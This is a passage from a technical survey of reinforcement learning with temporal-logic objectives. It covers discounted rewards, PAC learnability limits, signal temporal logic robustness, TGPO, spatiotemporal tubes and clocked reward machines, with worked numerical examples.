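Suppose the probabilities are slightly different. Action 1 now has a tiny chance of missing the goal, and the robot can move from the waiting state to the goal, but so rarely that it is almost certainly still waiting at step t. Action 2 is now certain to satisfy the formula, while action 1 is not. But the behaviour each action produces up to step t is almost the same as before, so the reward still favours action 1.

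No discounted reward works for every environment because the designer must fix the reward before the transition probabilities are chosen. Alur and colleagues also tried replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. If the robot earns 0 on each step before reaching the goal and 1 on each step after, its average is 1 however late it arrives, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. This works for reaching a goal and for staying safe, but not for GF b, "visit b again and again forever". For any reward machine that reads only labels, they construct an environment where a policy that always satisfies GF b but visits b rarely earns less than one that visits b constantly but has a small chance of failing at the start.

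### A tiny error can reverse the choice

The probability of satisfying the formula is also far more sensitive to small changes in the environment's transition probabilities than a discounted reward is. In an example from Littman and colleagues, a robot must stay in a good state forever and has two actions, which keep it there with probabilities p₁ and p₂ per step. If p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.999999, always taking action 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, while always taking action 2 satisfies it with probability 0 because the robot is bound to slip eventually. Swapping the two values reverses this result, although each probability changes by only one in a million.

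With discounted rewards, by contrast, the best policy in an accurate enough model is nearly the best in the real environment. Kearns and Singh showed this in 1998 with the simulation lemma.

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so ideally a policy with nearly the best reward would also have nearly the best satisfaction probability. The 2021 paper by Alur and colleagues proves that no translation from safety formulas to discounted rewards guarantees this in every environment, even if the translation adds states and actions as the product MDP does. The proof covers translations in which each step of the enlarged MDP takes a bounded number of steps in the original environment.

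### What a learning guarantee promises

The standard guarantee in learning theory is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user picks a tolerance, say 0.1, and a failure chance δ, say 0.05. An algorithm is PAC for a formula if, after some number of samples N, it has at least a 1 − δ chance of producing a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within the tolerance of the best possible. N can depend on the formula, the number of states and actions, the tolerance and δ, but not on the transition probabilities, so the user can know in advance when to stop. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

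For LTL, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such guarantees exist only for finitary formulas, whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "Deliver within 200 steps" is finitary, but "never enter O" and "eventually reach B" are not. The delivery formula isn't finitary either, because a robot can wander through empty cells for any length of time without satisfying or violating it.

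Their proof uses two environments that look the same until the robot leaves state g, which rarely happens. In the first, one action in g leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the robot stays in g. The actions swap roles in the second environment. In either environment, always taking the action that can lead to the goal satisfies "eventually reach the goal" with probability 1, and always taking the other satisfies it with probability 0.

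Until the robot has left g at least once, the data can't show which environment it is in. The chance that N samples contain no such exit is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case no algorithm can be right more than half the time in both environments. So in one of them it fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. Keeping that below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,300 samples for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. No single N is enough for every p. The argument extends to every other non-finitary formula, because each has an infinite trace with no finite prefix that determines whether the formula holds, and the environment can loop on that trace and leave it only rarely.

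Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms, including the one by Bozkurt and colleagues, on this pair of environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. The algorithms did learn the task, but the theorem implies that we cannot know beforehand how long that will take.

### Choosing a discount factor close to 1

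The simplest fix is to raise the discount factor. The limit theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues supports this, and in any finite environment the best-rewarded policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula once the discount factor passes some threshold below 1. But the threshold depends on the transition probabilities. At γ = 0.99999, the value used in their experiments, the ramp in the lift example would still earn more reward than the lift if the average wait were longer than 99,999 steps.

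*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a family of methods whose rewards match the LTL formula only in a limit of their settings that no training run can reach. Yang and colleagues conjectured that such objectives are PAC-learnable at any fixed setting, but that guarantee would apply to the substitute objective rather than the formula.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, argue that most earlier proofs either show only that suitable settings exist or give bounds so strict that learning may become inefficient. They add to the product MDP a counter of accepting visits and analyse how to choose the settings from facts about the environment, so the designer still needs to know those facts. Their evaluation is more direct than most because they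 used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in a known finite model, to compute each learned policy's satisfaction probability instead of inferring it from reward.

### Making the wait free

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives a reward of 1 at each accepting state and applies the discount γ only there, so time spent in other states doesn't reduce the return. In the lift example, with γ = 0.99, reaching the goal now gives a return of 100 however long it takes. The ramp scores 50 and the lift scores 100, for any ε.

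Eventual discounting also handles a case where raising an ordinary discount factor does not help. Suppose action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability 0.6 to a loop that visits one every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99, A scores about 50 and B scores 60. Moving γ closer to 1 widens B's lead, because B collects rewards twice as often when it succeeds. With eventual discounting, A scores 100 and B scores 60.

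Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the best score falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

2 · log(1/γ) · m.

Here m measures how well failed runs can score. It is the average number of accepting visits in a policy's failed runs, maximized over all policies. For a single delivery, a failed run never enters "done", so m is 0 and the best-scoring policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Patrols are harder, because a late enough failure again barely lowers the score. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always falls after 1,000 rounds scores almost twice as much as one that patrols forever half the time and fails at once the other half, though only the second ever satisfies the formula.

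In a finite environment, m is finite but can be very large. If the robot falls on one round in a million, failing runs last about a million rounds, and γ must be around 0.99999995 for the bound to drop to 0.1. So for patrols, the right discount factor again depends on the environment. When there are infinitely many policies, as for a neural network with continuous weights, m may be infinite.

When waiting carries no penalty, actions can also tie in value. If the robot is certain to reach the goal whenever it sets off, standing still for one step and then going has the same value as going now. A robot that always picks the action with the highest estimated value may therefore stand still forever.

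### Changing the meaning of the formula

Another solution is to put the discount into the logic. Geometric LTL, an early version by Littman and colleagues, gives every temporal operator a constant chance of expiring at each step. "Always g" then means "g holds until the operator expires". If it expires with probability 0.01 per step, a robot that violates g on one step in a million satisfies the formula with probability 0.9999 instead of 0, so a small error in the model no longer matters much.

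Alur, Bastani and colleagues object in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) that the meaning of geometric LTL is unclear when operators are nested. They use a discounted LTL that gives each trace a value between 0 and 1. For a discount λ, "eventually p" has value λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does. "Always q" has value 1 − λᵐ if q first fails at step m, and 1 if it never fails. The value of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two values.

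PAC learning is possible for this logic. If all operators share one discount, a reward machine can express the formula exactly, but if the discounts differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

Discounted LTL removes the disagreement between reward and formula by changing the formula's meaning so that it agrees with the reward. In the lift example, discounted LTL, like the reward, gives the ramp the higher value, 0.495 to 0.089 at λ = 0.99.

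The effect on safety is more worrying. Suppose the delivery robot must eventually reach B and always avoid O, again with λ = 0.99. A safe route takes 100 steps and is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. Another route takes 80 steps but enters O at step 70. It earns 0.45 for reaching B and 0.51 for avoiding O until then. The route is worth the lower of the two, 0.45, which is still more than the safe route. In ordinary LTL, entering O at any step violates the formula, but here the robot can score higher by entering O on a faster route, once enough steps have passed.

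### Knowing more about the environment

The impossibility proofs rely on events that can be arbitrarily rare, so a known lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities restores the guarantee. If no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, then trying an action about 4,600 times in one state will reveal any particular transition with 99% confidence. If the lower bound is one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million tries for every state and action. An engineer might be able to justify a lower bound for a wheel slipping, but it is much harder to justify one for a child running into the road.

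Jothimurugan and colleagues also list known topology, meaning a map of which transitions are possible, and credit the result to Fu and Topcu (2014). In the example with the good state, the map is enough to identify the better action, because it shows which action can never slip. But a map is not always enough. Suppose both actions leave g with the same tiny probability, but one then reaches the goal 90% of the time and the other 10%. The map is the same whichever action is better, so the learner again has to wait for rare exits to find out. According to Yang and colleagues, Fu and Topcu's guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, which is generally unknown too.

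A weaker option is to accept whatever accuracy the data allow. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) that runs for a set time and returns a policy with a bound on its error. The bound can be as large as 1, in which case it gives no information about the error.

### Vehicles and trips that end

Most driving tasks can avoid this problem because trips end. If a formula's truth depends only on the first H steps, it is enough to give a reward of 1 at the end of the run if the formula is satisfied and 0 if it isn't, even with discounting. Every successful run gets its reward at step H, so discounting scales every policy's expected reward by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. The best-rewarded policy is therefore the one most likely to satisfy the formula, and PAC algorithms exist for this case.

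The reward has to come at step H. If the program gives it on arrival and discounts it, the preference for early success comes back. The policy also needs the remaining time as an input, since a gamble that is right near the deadline can be wrong earlier.

The deadline now affects which controller is better. The lift at ε = 0.001 beats the ramp when the deadline is 1,000 steps, succeeding 63% of the time, but loses to it at 500 steps, succeeding 39% of the time. Finite traces also remove some distinctions between formulas. Alur and colleagues note that on such traces, GF p ("p again and again") and FG p ("eventually p for good") both mean only that p holds at the last step.

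A car that makes ten decisions a second on trips of up to two hours can take 72,000 steps per trip. A discount factor of 0.99 would shrink a reward at the end of the longest trip to about 10⁻³¹⁴ of its value, which ordinary neural-network arithmetic rounds to zero. The discount within a trip therefore has to be absent or extremely weak.

The time limit makes the formula less sensitive to small errors. If a hazard causes a crash with probability 10⁻⁸ per step, "never crash" has probability 0 over an endless run but about 0.9993 over one trip. That is still about 720 crashes per million trips. A PAC guarantee with a tolerance of 0.01 would allow 10,000 more failed trips per million than the best possible policy. For a vehicle, the guarantee is therefore useful only if its tolerance is much smaller, which requires more samples.

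### Deep networks

The positive results don't carry over to deep networks, because the PAC guarantees assume a finite number of states and an algorithm designed to explore them. A car's camera can produce more images than any algorithm could visit. Even for a finite task, the existence of a PAC algorithm doesn't show that PPO with a neural network will find a good policy.

The impossibility results cover every algorithm, including deep learning, but they concern the worst-case environment, so learning need not fail on a particular road or factory floor. Voloshin and colleagues compare this to SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles), which are useful in practice although the general problem is hard.

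Their tests included a simplified driving simulator in which a car had to circle a track forever without crashing. They trained the network with PPO and eventual discounting, and the final policy drove the circuit as intended. But they judged this from its trajectories, because computing a policy's satisfaction probability in a continuous environment was "currently a challenging open problem". The test therefore doesn't show how close the policy came to the highest achievable probability.

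## Scoring trajectories with signal temporal logic

Most vehicle tasks involve times and distances, such as "reach the goal within four steps" or "recharge every fifteen minutes". Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, can express both and gives every trajectory a graded robustness score. Training directly on this score works badly, even though it seems suited to a learner that rarely earns any reward.

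### The rules for robustness

The simplest STL formula is a predicate μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ maps the state x to a number. If d is the distance to the goal in metres, "within 1 m of the goal" becomes 1 − d ≥ 0. Larger formulas combine predicates using the ordinary logical connectives and the operators F[a,b], G[a,b] and U[a,b], which mean "eventually", "always" and "until", restricted to the window from a to b steps after the current one.

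The robustness ρ(φ, t) of a formula φ at step t follows from the robustness of its parts.

| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(xₜ) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′) |

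A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative one that it violates it.

Suppose a robot must come within 1 m of the goal within 4 steps and always stay at least 0.5 m from obstacles:

F[0,4] (1 − d_goal ≥ 0) ∧ G[0,4] (d_obstacle − 0.5 ≥ 0).

| Step | Distance to goal | 1 − d_goal | Distance to obstacle | d_obstacle − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 3 | 2.5 |
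| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 |

"Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 0.6, and "always" takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.2. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness is min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2.

If the robot finishes 0.1 m from the goal instead of 0.4 m, the goal part rises to 0.9, but the score is min(0.9, 0.2), which is still 0.2. Of the ten distances in the table, only the clearance at step 2 affects the score, so a learner that improves any of the others does not raise its score.

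The score has a useful physical meaning, because the trajectory still satisfies the formula if disturbances change every distance in the table by less than 0.2 m. But the minimum can compare unrelated quantities. If a formula requires a cart to stay within 0.5 m of the centre and to slow down below 0.01 m/s, the speed margin can never exceed 0.01, so no satisfying trajectory can score more than 0.01 however well centred the cart is. The designer has to rescale the predicates, which brings back some of the manual tuning that specifications were supposed to remove.

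Maximizing average robustness also differs from maximizing the probability of satisfaction. Suppose one policy scores 0.2 on every run, and another scores 1.0 on 60% of its runs and −0.5 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.4, but violates the formula on 40% of its runs. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) therefore uses average robustness only to evaluate finished policies, not as a training objective.

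### Late reward and missing history

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) was an early attempt to learn from STL in a system with unknown dynamics. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues explained why ordinary Q-learning doesn't fit the problem in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016).

One reason is that robustness for a formula that covers T steps is undefined until the run is T steps long. Another is that robustness is computed from maxima and minima, while Q-learning maximizes a sum of rewards.

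The other is the need for memory, as in the corridor example. With time windows, the right action depends on how much time is left and, if the robot has to stay in a region for a while, how long it has been there. An automaton supplies the memory for LTL, but Aksaray and colleagues considered one hard to build for STL because of the time windows.

They instead include a window of recent states in the policy's input. If the inner part of a formula needs τ consecutive states to evaluate, the policy sees the last τ states. The number of possible windows grows quickly with τ. Consider a drone on a two-hour mission that must visit a charging station at least every 15 minutes, G[0,105] F[0,15] (at a station), with one observation per minute. The window holds 16 states. On a floor of 400 cells, there are 400¹⁶ sequences of that length, about 4 × 10⁴¹. If the drone can only stay put or move to one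 of four neighbouring cells at each step, about 12 trillion of those sequences are possible.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaced the window with one flag for each inner formula. For the drone, the flag is set to 1 at a charging station and then falls by 1/15 per minute. If the flag reaches 0 and the drone is still not at a station, the drone has missed the deadline. For an inner "always", the flag rises while the condition holds and drops to 0 when the condition fails. The flag in this example has 16 possible values, so the floor gives 6,400 states instead of trillions. But the method accepts only formulas with an outer "always" or "eventually" around one inner layer of the same operators.

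To get a reward at every step, both methods use a smooth stand-in for the maximum. The largest of x₁, …, xₙ is close to

(1/β) · log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)),

and the approximation improves as β grows. They drop the logarithm, which leaves a sum that Q-learning can maximize. When the formula starts with "eventually" and the aim is satisfaction, the robot earns e^β at every step where the inner formula holds and 1 at every step where it doesn't.

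Venkataraman and colleagues state that the resulting policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible by at most log(T − τ + 2)/β, which is 0.09 for about 100 steps and β = 50. The bound holds when actions have deterministic outcomes, but it can fail when outcomes are random, because dropping the logarithm can then change which policy scores highest. Suppose one route always takes the robot through the target region for a single step, while another gets it there half the time and then lets it stay for 50 steps. On average, the second route collects about 25 rewards of size e^β and the first collects one, so the sum favours the second route. Its satisfaction probability is 0.5, compared with 1 for the first route, so the shortfall is far larger than 0.09. The per-step wall penalty in the example from Littman and colleagues causes the same kind of error.

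### A score for each stretch of the run

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, objected that a single score for a whole run rewards or punishes every state equally. They instead cut the run into short slices. For a formula "always φ" or "eventually φ", they score each state by its bounded-horizon nominal robustness, which is the robustness of φ computed from that state to the end of its slice. Any deep reinforcement learning algorithm can use this score as a running reward after a short delay.

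Their first test was the cart-pole, a cart that must balance a pole by moving left and right. The usual reward is 1 for every step with the pole up, and a cart can collect it while drifting slowly towards the edge, as long as the run ends before it gets there. Their formula requires the pole to stay within 2 degrees of vertical, the cart to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, and its speed to drop below 0.01 repeatedly. They used slices of 15 steps and replaced the minimum and maximum with products and sums scaled between 0 and 1, so that every part of the formula influences the score. From very early in training, the controller that learned from this reward kept the pole up for longer than one trained on the usual reward. Pole-balancing time is a fair measure for that comparison because it isn't based on the formula, but it doesn't show how often the controller satisfied the formula.

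Adding up local scores can also change which trajectory is best. If the robot in the worked example passes 0.4 m from the obstacle at step 2 instead of 0.7 m, its obstacle margins are 2.5, 0.7, −0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. These add up to 5.6, even though the robot breaks the rule at step 2. A robot that obeys the rule with a margin of 1.0 at all five steps scores only 5.0.

### Gradients through a model

If engineers have a differentiable model of the robot, the training program can compute the gradient of the robustness with respect to the network's weights, as with the softened LTL labels. The minimum makes this harder because its gradient is zero for every term except the smallest.

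Several groups have therefore smoothed the minimum and maximum, beginning in the list that Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai give with a 2017 paper by Pant, Abbas and Mangharam. A common smooth minimum of x₁, …, xₙ is

−(1/β) · log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)).

For the goal and obstacle parts of the worked example, 0.6 and 0.2, the smooth minimum with β = 10 is 0.198. Ending closer to the goal (0.9 and 0.2) raises this only to 0.200. With β = 2, the same change raises the score from 0.014 to 0.090, a much clearer signal. But at β = 2, a trajectory with both margins at 0.2 scores −0.147, even though it satisfies the formula. The smooth maximum overestimates instead, so it can give a violating trajectory a positive score. A smaller β therefore gives a more usable slope but a less accurate score, and the final check still requires the true robustness.

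The best measurements of gradient training come from Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), who used it as a baseline for their own method in *TGPO*. It did well on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, much worse on a quadrotor, and failed completely on a four-legged "ant". They suspect that the simulator's approximate gradients did not match the ant's real motion, which changes suddenly when its feet hit the ground. This failure may not apply to every simulator and algorithm, since Bozkurt, Belta and Lin used gradient-based algorithms to train one-legged and two-legged robots from LTL. Long runs can also cause problems, because gradients can vanish or explode when traced back through hundreds of steps. However, on a simple moving point, the gradient baseline maintained its performance when the runs became ten times longer.

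If no model is available, the program can learn one from data, but Meng and colleagues point out that the learned model's errors build up over long runs.

### The formula as a constraint

Designers often care about something the formula leaves out, such as energy. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) adds flags to the state and turns the task into a constrained MDP, in which the policy minimizes one expected cost, such as energy, while keeping another within a limit. Satisfying the STL formula becomes the constraint.

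Lagrangian relaxation is the usual way to train a neural network under a constraint. The program scores a policy by its energy use plus λ times its shortfall from the required satisfaction probability, and adjusts the weight λ during training. If the requirement is 95% and the current policy reaches 80%, the program raises λ until satisfying the formula outweighs saving energy, then lowers it once the policy exceeds 95%. Ikemoto and Ushio applied this idea to deep reinforcement learning with STL constraints in 2022.

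This way, the designer doesn't have to guess a penalty. But the two difficulties that Aksaray and colleagues described remain, because the program still needs whole runs, or some memory of them, to measure the shortfall. A 95% constraint also allows one run in twenty to fail.

### TGPO: choosing the times first

Meng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the times that a formula leaves unspecified. For example, F[0,160] A ∧ F[0,160] B requires the robot to visit A and B, in either order, at any time within 160 steps. Choosing specific times, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B, turns the task into a sequence of ordinary goals, which reinforcement learning handles well. Their algorithm, Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO), picks such times and trains a policy to meet them.

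It first breaks the formula into "reach" tasks, which require a condition to hold at one moment, and "invariance" tasks, which require it to hold throughout an interval.

| Part of the formula | Tasks | Time variable |
|---|---|---|
| G[a,b] μ | keep μ from a to b | none |
| F[a,b] μ | reach μ at time τ | τ between a and b |
| μ₁ U[a,b] μ₂ | reach μ₂ at time τ, keep μ₁ from a to τ | τ between a and b |

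In a nested formula, the inner formula's times are counted from the time set by the outer one. For example, if the robot must reach a region at some time τ and then stay there for 5 steps, the task of staying runs from τ to τ + 5. Tasks of reaching or staying in a region become subgoals, which the program sorts by start time, and tasks of avoiding a region become constraints.

The policy then takes as input the chosen times and an augmented state. This state contains the robot's physical state, the current time step, the number of subgoals completed as of this step and as of the previous one, a flag for the current subgoal, and one bit per constraint that switches permanently to 0 when the robot violates that constraint. For a "stay" subgoal, the flag only reflects whether the robot is in the region at the start and end of the interval. A robot that leaves and returns in between still advances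 to the next subgoal, so other parts of the reward have to discourage such exits.

The reward has four terms:

- **Distance** is the margin of the current subgoal's predicate, with weight 0.5. It tells the robot at every step whether it is getting closer.
- **Progress** pays 20 when the robot completes a subgoal.
- **Success** pays 20 when it has completed all subgoals without breaking a constraint.
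- **Violation** costs between 1.5 and 3.5, depending on the robot, for a broken constraint. Since a broken constraint stays broken, the cost recurs at every later step, and an early collision costs far more than a late one. The formula treats them alike.

At the last step, the program adds the robustness of the whole run. It trains the policy with PPO, which also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward a run will collect.

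TGPO uses the critic to search for good times, since many choices are infeasible, such as a time for A that is too early for the robot to get there. The search uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk over possible times. Each step proposes a small change and accepts it if the critic predicts more reward. Otherwise, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d), where d is the predicted drop in reward. The walk therefore spends most of its time on promising choices without getting stuck on the first one. An untrained critic predicts reward poorly, so only part of each training batch comes from this search. A similar share is random, and a tenth comes from a store of the times that have produced the highest robustness so far. After training, the program starts each run by sampling candidate times, keeps those that the critic rates highest, and runs the policy with them.

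One formula required the ant to visit two regions within 160 steps and avoid an obstacle for 200. The critic gave low values to plans that scheduled the first visit before about step 40 or both visits at nearly the same time. Two groups of good plans remained, one for each order of visiting the regions, and the same policy could follow plans from either group.

### How well TGPO works

Meng and colleagues tested TGPO in five simulated environments: a moving point, a wheeled robot, the seven-jointed arm, the quadrotor and the ant. They wrote 10 STL tasks for each environment, half with at most two layers of temporal operators and half with deeper nesting. They trained every method with 7 random seeds. Runs lasted 100 steps, or 200 for the ant.

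With critic-guided sampling, TGPO succeeded in 86.46% of tests on the quadrotor and 61.57% on the ant, where most of the baselines succeeded in less than 10%. On the moving point, TGPO succeeded in 87.53% of tests, slightly more than the 84.11% for the trajectory-window method of Aksaray and colleagues, but that method's success rate fell sharply in the other environments. The test procedure favoured the baselines because they had ten attempts from each starting state and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO had only one attempt.

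The tasks favoured TGPO because they left out formulas of the form "always eventually", which it does not handle. These formulas describe repeated visits, such as the drone's trips to the charging station, which were the main examples in the papers that introduced windows and flags. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how those methods perform on the tasks they were designed for.

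An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method and trained again, used all ten tasks for the moving point.

| Memory in the state | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| time and flags | robustness only | 11.73% |
| time and flags | robustness, violation | 46.85% |
| time and flags | robustness, violation, progress | 49.80% |
| time and flags | robustness, violation, distance | 84.59% |
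| time only | robustness, violation, distance | 47.51% |
| none | robustness, violation, distance | 11.43% |
| full method | full method | 88.99% |

The first row has full memory but almost no useful reward, while the row without memory has a rich reward. Both fail nine times out of ten, so a lack of either memory or useful reward is enough to prevent learning, even in the easiest environment. Most of the improvement comes from the distance term, a conventional shaping reward that could be used only after the program had chosen the order and times of the subgoals.

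The evidence for the critic-guided search is weaker. Sampling times at random gave 80.33%, and sampling them only by the critic lowered this to 53.79%. Mixing the two gave 88.99%, but the standard deviations were about 9 points over seven seeds, so the gain over random sampling could be partly luck.

TGPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and it doesn't support "or" and "always eventually". In principle, it could handle "or" by adding a yes-or-no variable to indicate which side to satisfy, and "always eventually" by using a separate time variable for each moment that "always" covers. For the drone, that would mean 106 variables, and Meng and colleagues have tested TGPO with at most five.

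### Tubes and funnels

A spatiotemporal tube specifies more than a list of times, because it fixes in advance where the robot may be at every moment. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, September 2026) presents a method that trains a policy to stay inside such a tube.

The tube is a region Γ(t) that moves and changes size over time. By definition, it counts as valid for a formula only if every trajectory that stays inside it has positive robustness. Their satisfaction lemma follows at once: if the robot is in Γ(t) at every step, it satisfies the formula. For a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward is

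k · (r(t) − distance from x to c(t)),

which is positive inside the tube, largest at the centre and negative outside. The policy needs only the current state and the time, because a separate program has dealt with the logic before training starts. If the formula lets a spacecraft pass through either of two regions, the tube simply leads through one of them. This is how the method covers the "or" and the nested operators that TGPO leaves out.

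Funnels, an older method related to tubes, bound the robustness value itself and tighten the bounds over time, so the score has to rise on schedule. Robustness is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of the formula is failing, whereas a tube constrains every coordinate of the robot directly. Controllers that use an explicit equation to follow a tube or funnel also tend not to account for actuator limits. In the spacecraft test, the torque computed from the equation exceeded what the actuators could supply, while the learned policy stayed within 700 newton-metres because its network cannot output more. Building the tube took 0.91 seconds, and training took about 15 minutes.

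The lemma applies only if the robot stays in the tube, which the reward doesn't guarantee. In a cart-pole test, the cart had to swing the pole up within 5 seconds, keep it within 15 degrees of vertical, and be between 4 and 5 on the track from second 10 to second 12. The trained cart briefly left its tube during those two seconds. Jagabathula and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the policy recovered where an explicit controller might have failed. They maintain that the run satisfied the formula overall, which may be true but doesn't follow from the lemma. They acknowledge that in a safety-critical setting such an excursion could mean a collision, and they leave hard guarantees to future work.

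For box-shaped tubes, which the cart-pole test used, the reward adds up the margins of the separate coordinates, so a large margin in one coordinate can make up for being outside the box in another. With equal weights, a robot 1.0 inside the box in one direction and 0.3 outside in the other gets a reward of 0.7, while a robot inside by 0.5 and 0.1 gets only 0.6.

A tube can also be impossible to follow. The lemma assumes that the trajectory stays inside the tube, but does not guarantee that the robot is fast or agile enough to do so. If the tube goes left around an obstacle and only the right-hand route is feasible, the policy cannot switch to that route.

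### Reward machines with clocks

The reward machines described earlier give a robot reward for moving through the stages of a task, but they don't track elapsed time. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (August 2026) add time tracking by translating STL into an automaton with a clock.

If a robot must return within 1 second whenever it leaves a region, each departure starts a new deadline, and the automaton must track that deadline while still checking for later departures. Their automaton does this by splitting into two copies. One continues checking for departures, and the other resets its clock to zero and moves to "done" if the robot returns in time or to "failed" if it doesn't. Every copy must succeed. The reward machine stores a list of these copies with their clock readings and adds it to the state that the policy receives as input. The list grows with the number of running deadlines rather than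 the length of the history. The method accepts any nesting of operators.

The machine also softens its predicates, as Bozkurt, Belta and Lin did for LTL. If the region runs from 3 to 5 and the robot is at 3.1, the machine might count it as inside with probability 0.6. It splits the remaining 0.4, the probability that the robot has left, equally between the watching copy and the copy with the new deadline, which then hold 0.8 and 0.2 of the total probability. The reward is proportional to the probability in accepting states, so it drops as the robot nears the edge.

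They prove that a policy whose expected return equals the maximum of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This condition is very demanding because a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step. A robot that has to travel before it reaches B earns less on the way, so the result can't certify a policy for "eventually reach B" unless the robot starts there. The result also doesn't establish how often a policy with a return of 0.95 satisfies its formula.

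The experiments used five simulated machines, from a cart-pole to a robotic hand. Each had one signal, the horizontal position of its cart, arm or hand. The simpler task was to go beyond 3, then below −3, and never leave the range from −6 to 6. The harder task also required the machine to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to either side. The baselines were a recurrent network, which learns what to remember, and networks that received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the signal. All of them used PPO, and the baselines received robustness as their reward at each step.

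On the simpler task, the reward machine quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate and beat the baselines in every environment except Fetch, a robot arm, where the baselines were competitive. On the harder task, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near 100%. A version without softened predicates satisfied the formula about as often, but with smaller margins. The learning curves use a filter that keeps recent maximum values, which makes every method look steadier than it was.

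The harder task combines "or" with a deadline that recurs for the whole run, a kind of formula that TGPO leaves out. But its geometry is much simpler than that of TGPO's tasks, with a single coordinate and no obstacles. The baselines included neither TGPO nor the tube method, so the results can't be used to rank the three methods. The memory list held at most 50 entries in these tests. When the list is full, the machine discards new deadlines and their rewards, so it can fail on a formula that triggers many deadlines at once.

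*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) combines the two ideas more loosely. The designer writes the reward machine by hand and uses short STL formulas to define the events that move it from one state to the next. A formula about the last 10 steps needs only a short memory. Until the formula's time window ends, a monitor gives a range of possible robustness values instead of a single value. For example, if a robot has so far kept margins of 2.5 and 0.7 from an obstacle, the final robustness of "always keep clear" can be at most 0.7 but could still be negative.

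In their cart-pole task, an STL rule corrected a failure caused by a handwritten reward. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there with the pole upright. It earned 1 per step before reaching A, 2 per step after, and 10 per step in B. Some policies kept collecting 2 per step and never went to B. The designers described this failure in STL as 300 consecutive steps on the left side, starting between steps 100 and 200, and ended any episode that matched. All ten training runs with the rule reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some of the ten without it stayed at around 800, having learned only to reach A. The rule worked because the designers had already seen the failure and knew how to describe it.

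## Splitting long tasks and following formulas not seen in training

Suppose the delivery robot can now collect its parcel from either room A or room C, and must then take it to room B without entering O. Room C is close to the start, but it lies at the bottom of a ramp that the robot can't climb back up. The only other exit leads through O, so a robot that goes to C can never finish the task.

A single reward for the whole formula does not reflect this. The automaton moves to "B still to visit" whichever room the robot visits first, and any reward for partial progress is the same. Training therefore tends to perfect the easier trip, to C. The robot then rarely visits A, so it is unlikely to discover that it can reach B from there. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the same problem in a warehouse with two corners, one of them a dead end, and call it myopic learning. More exploration can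 correct the mistake, but a long formula may contain many such choices.

### From a formula to a graph of short tasks

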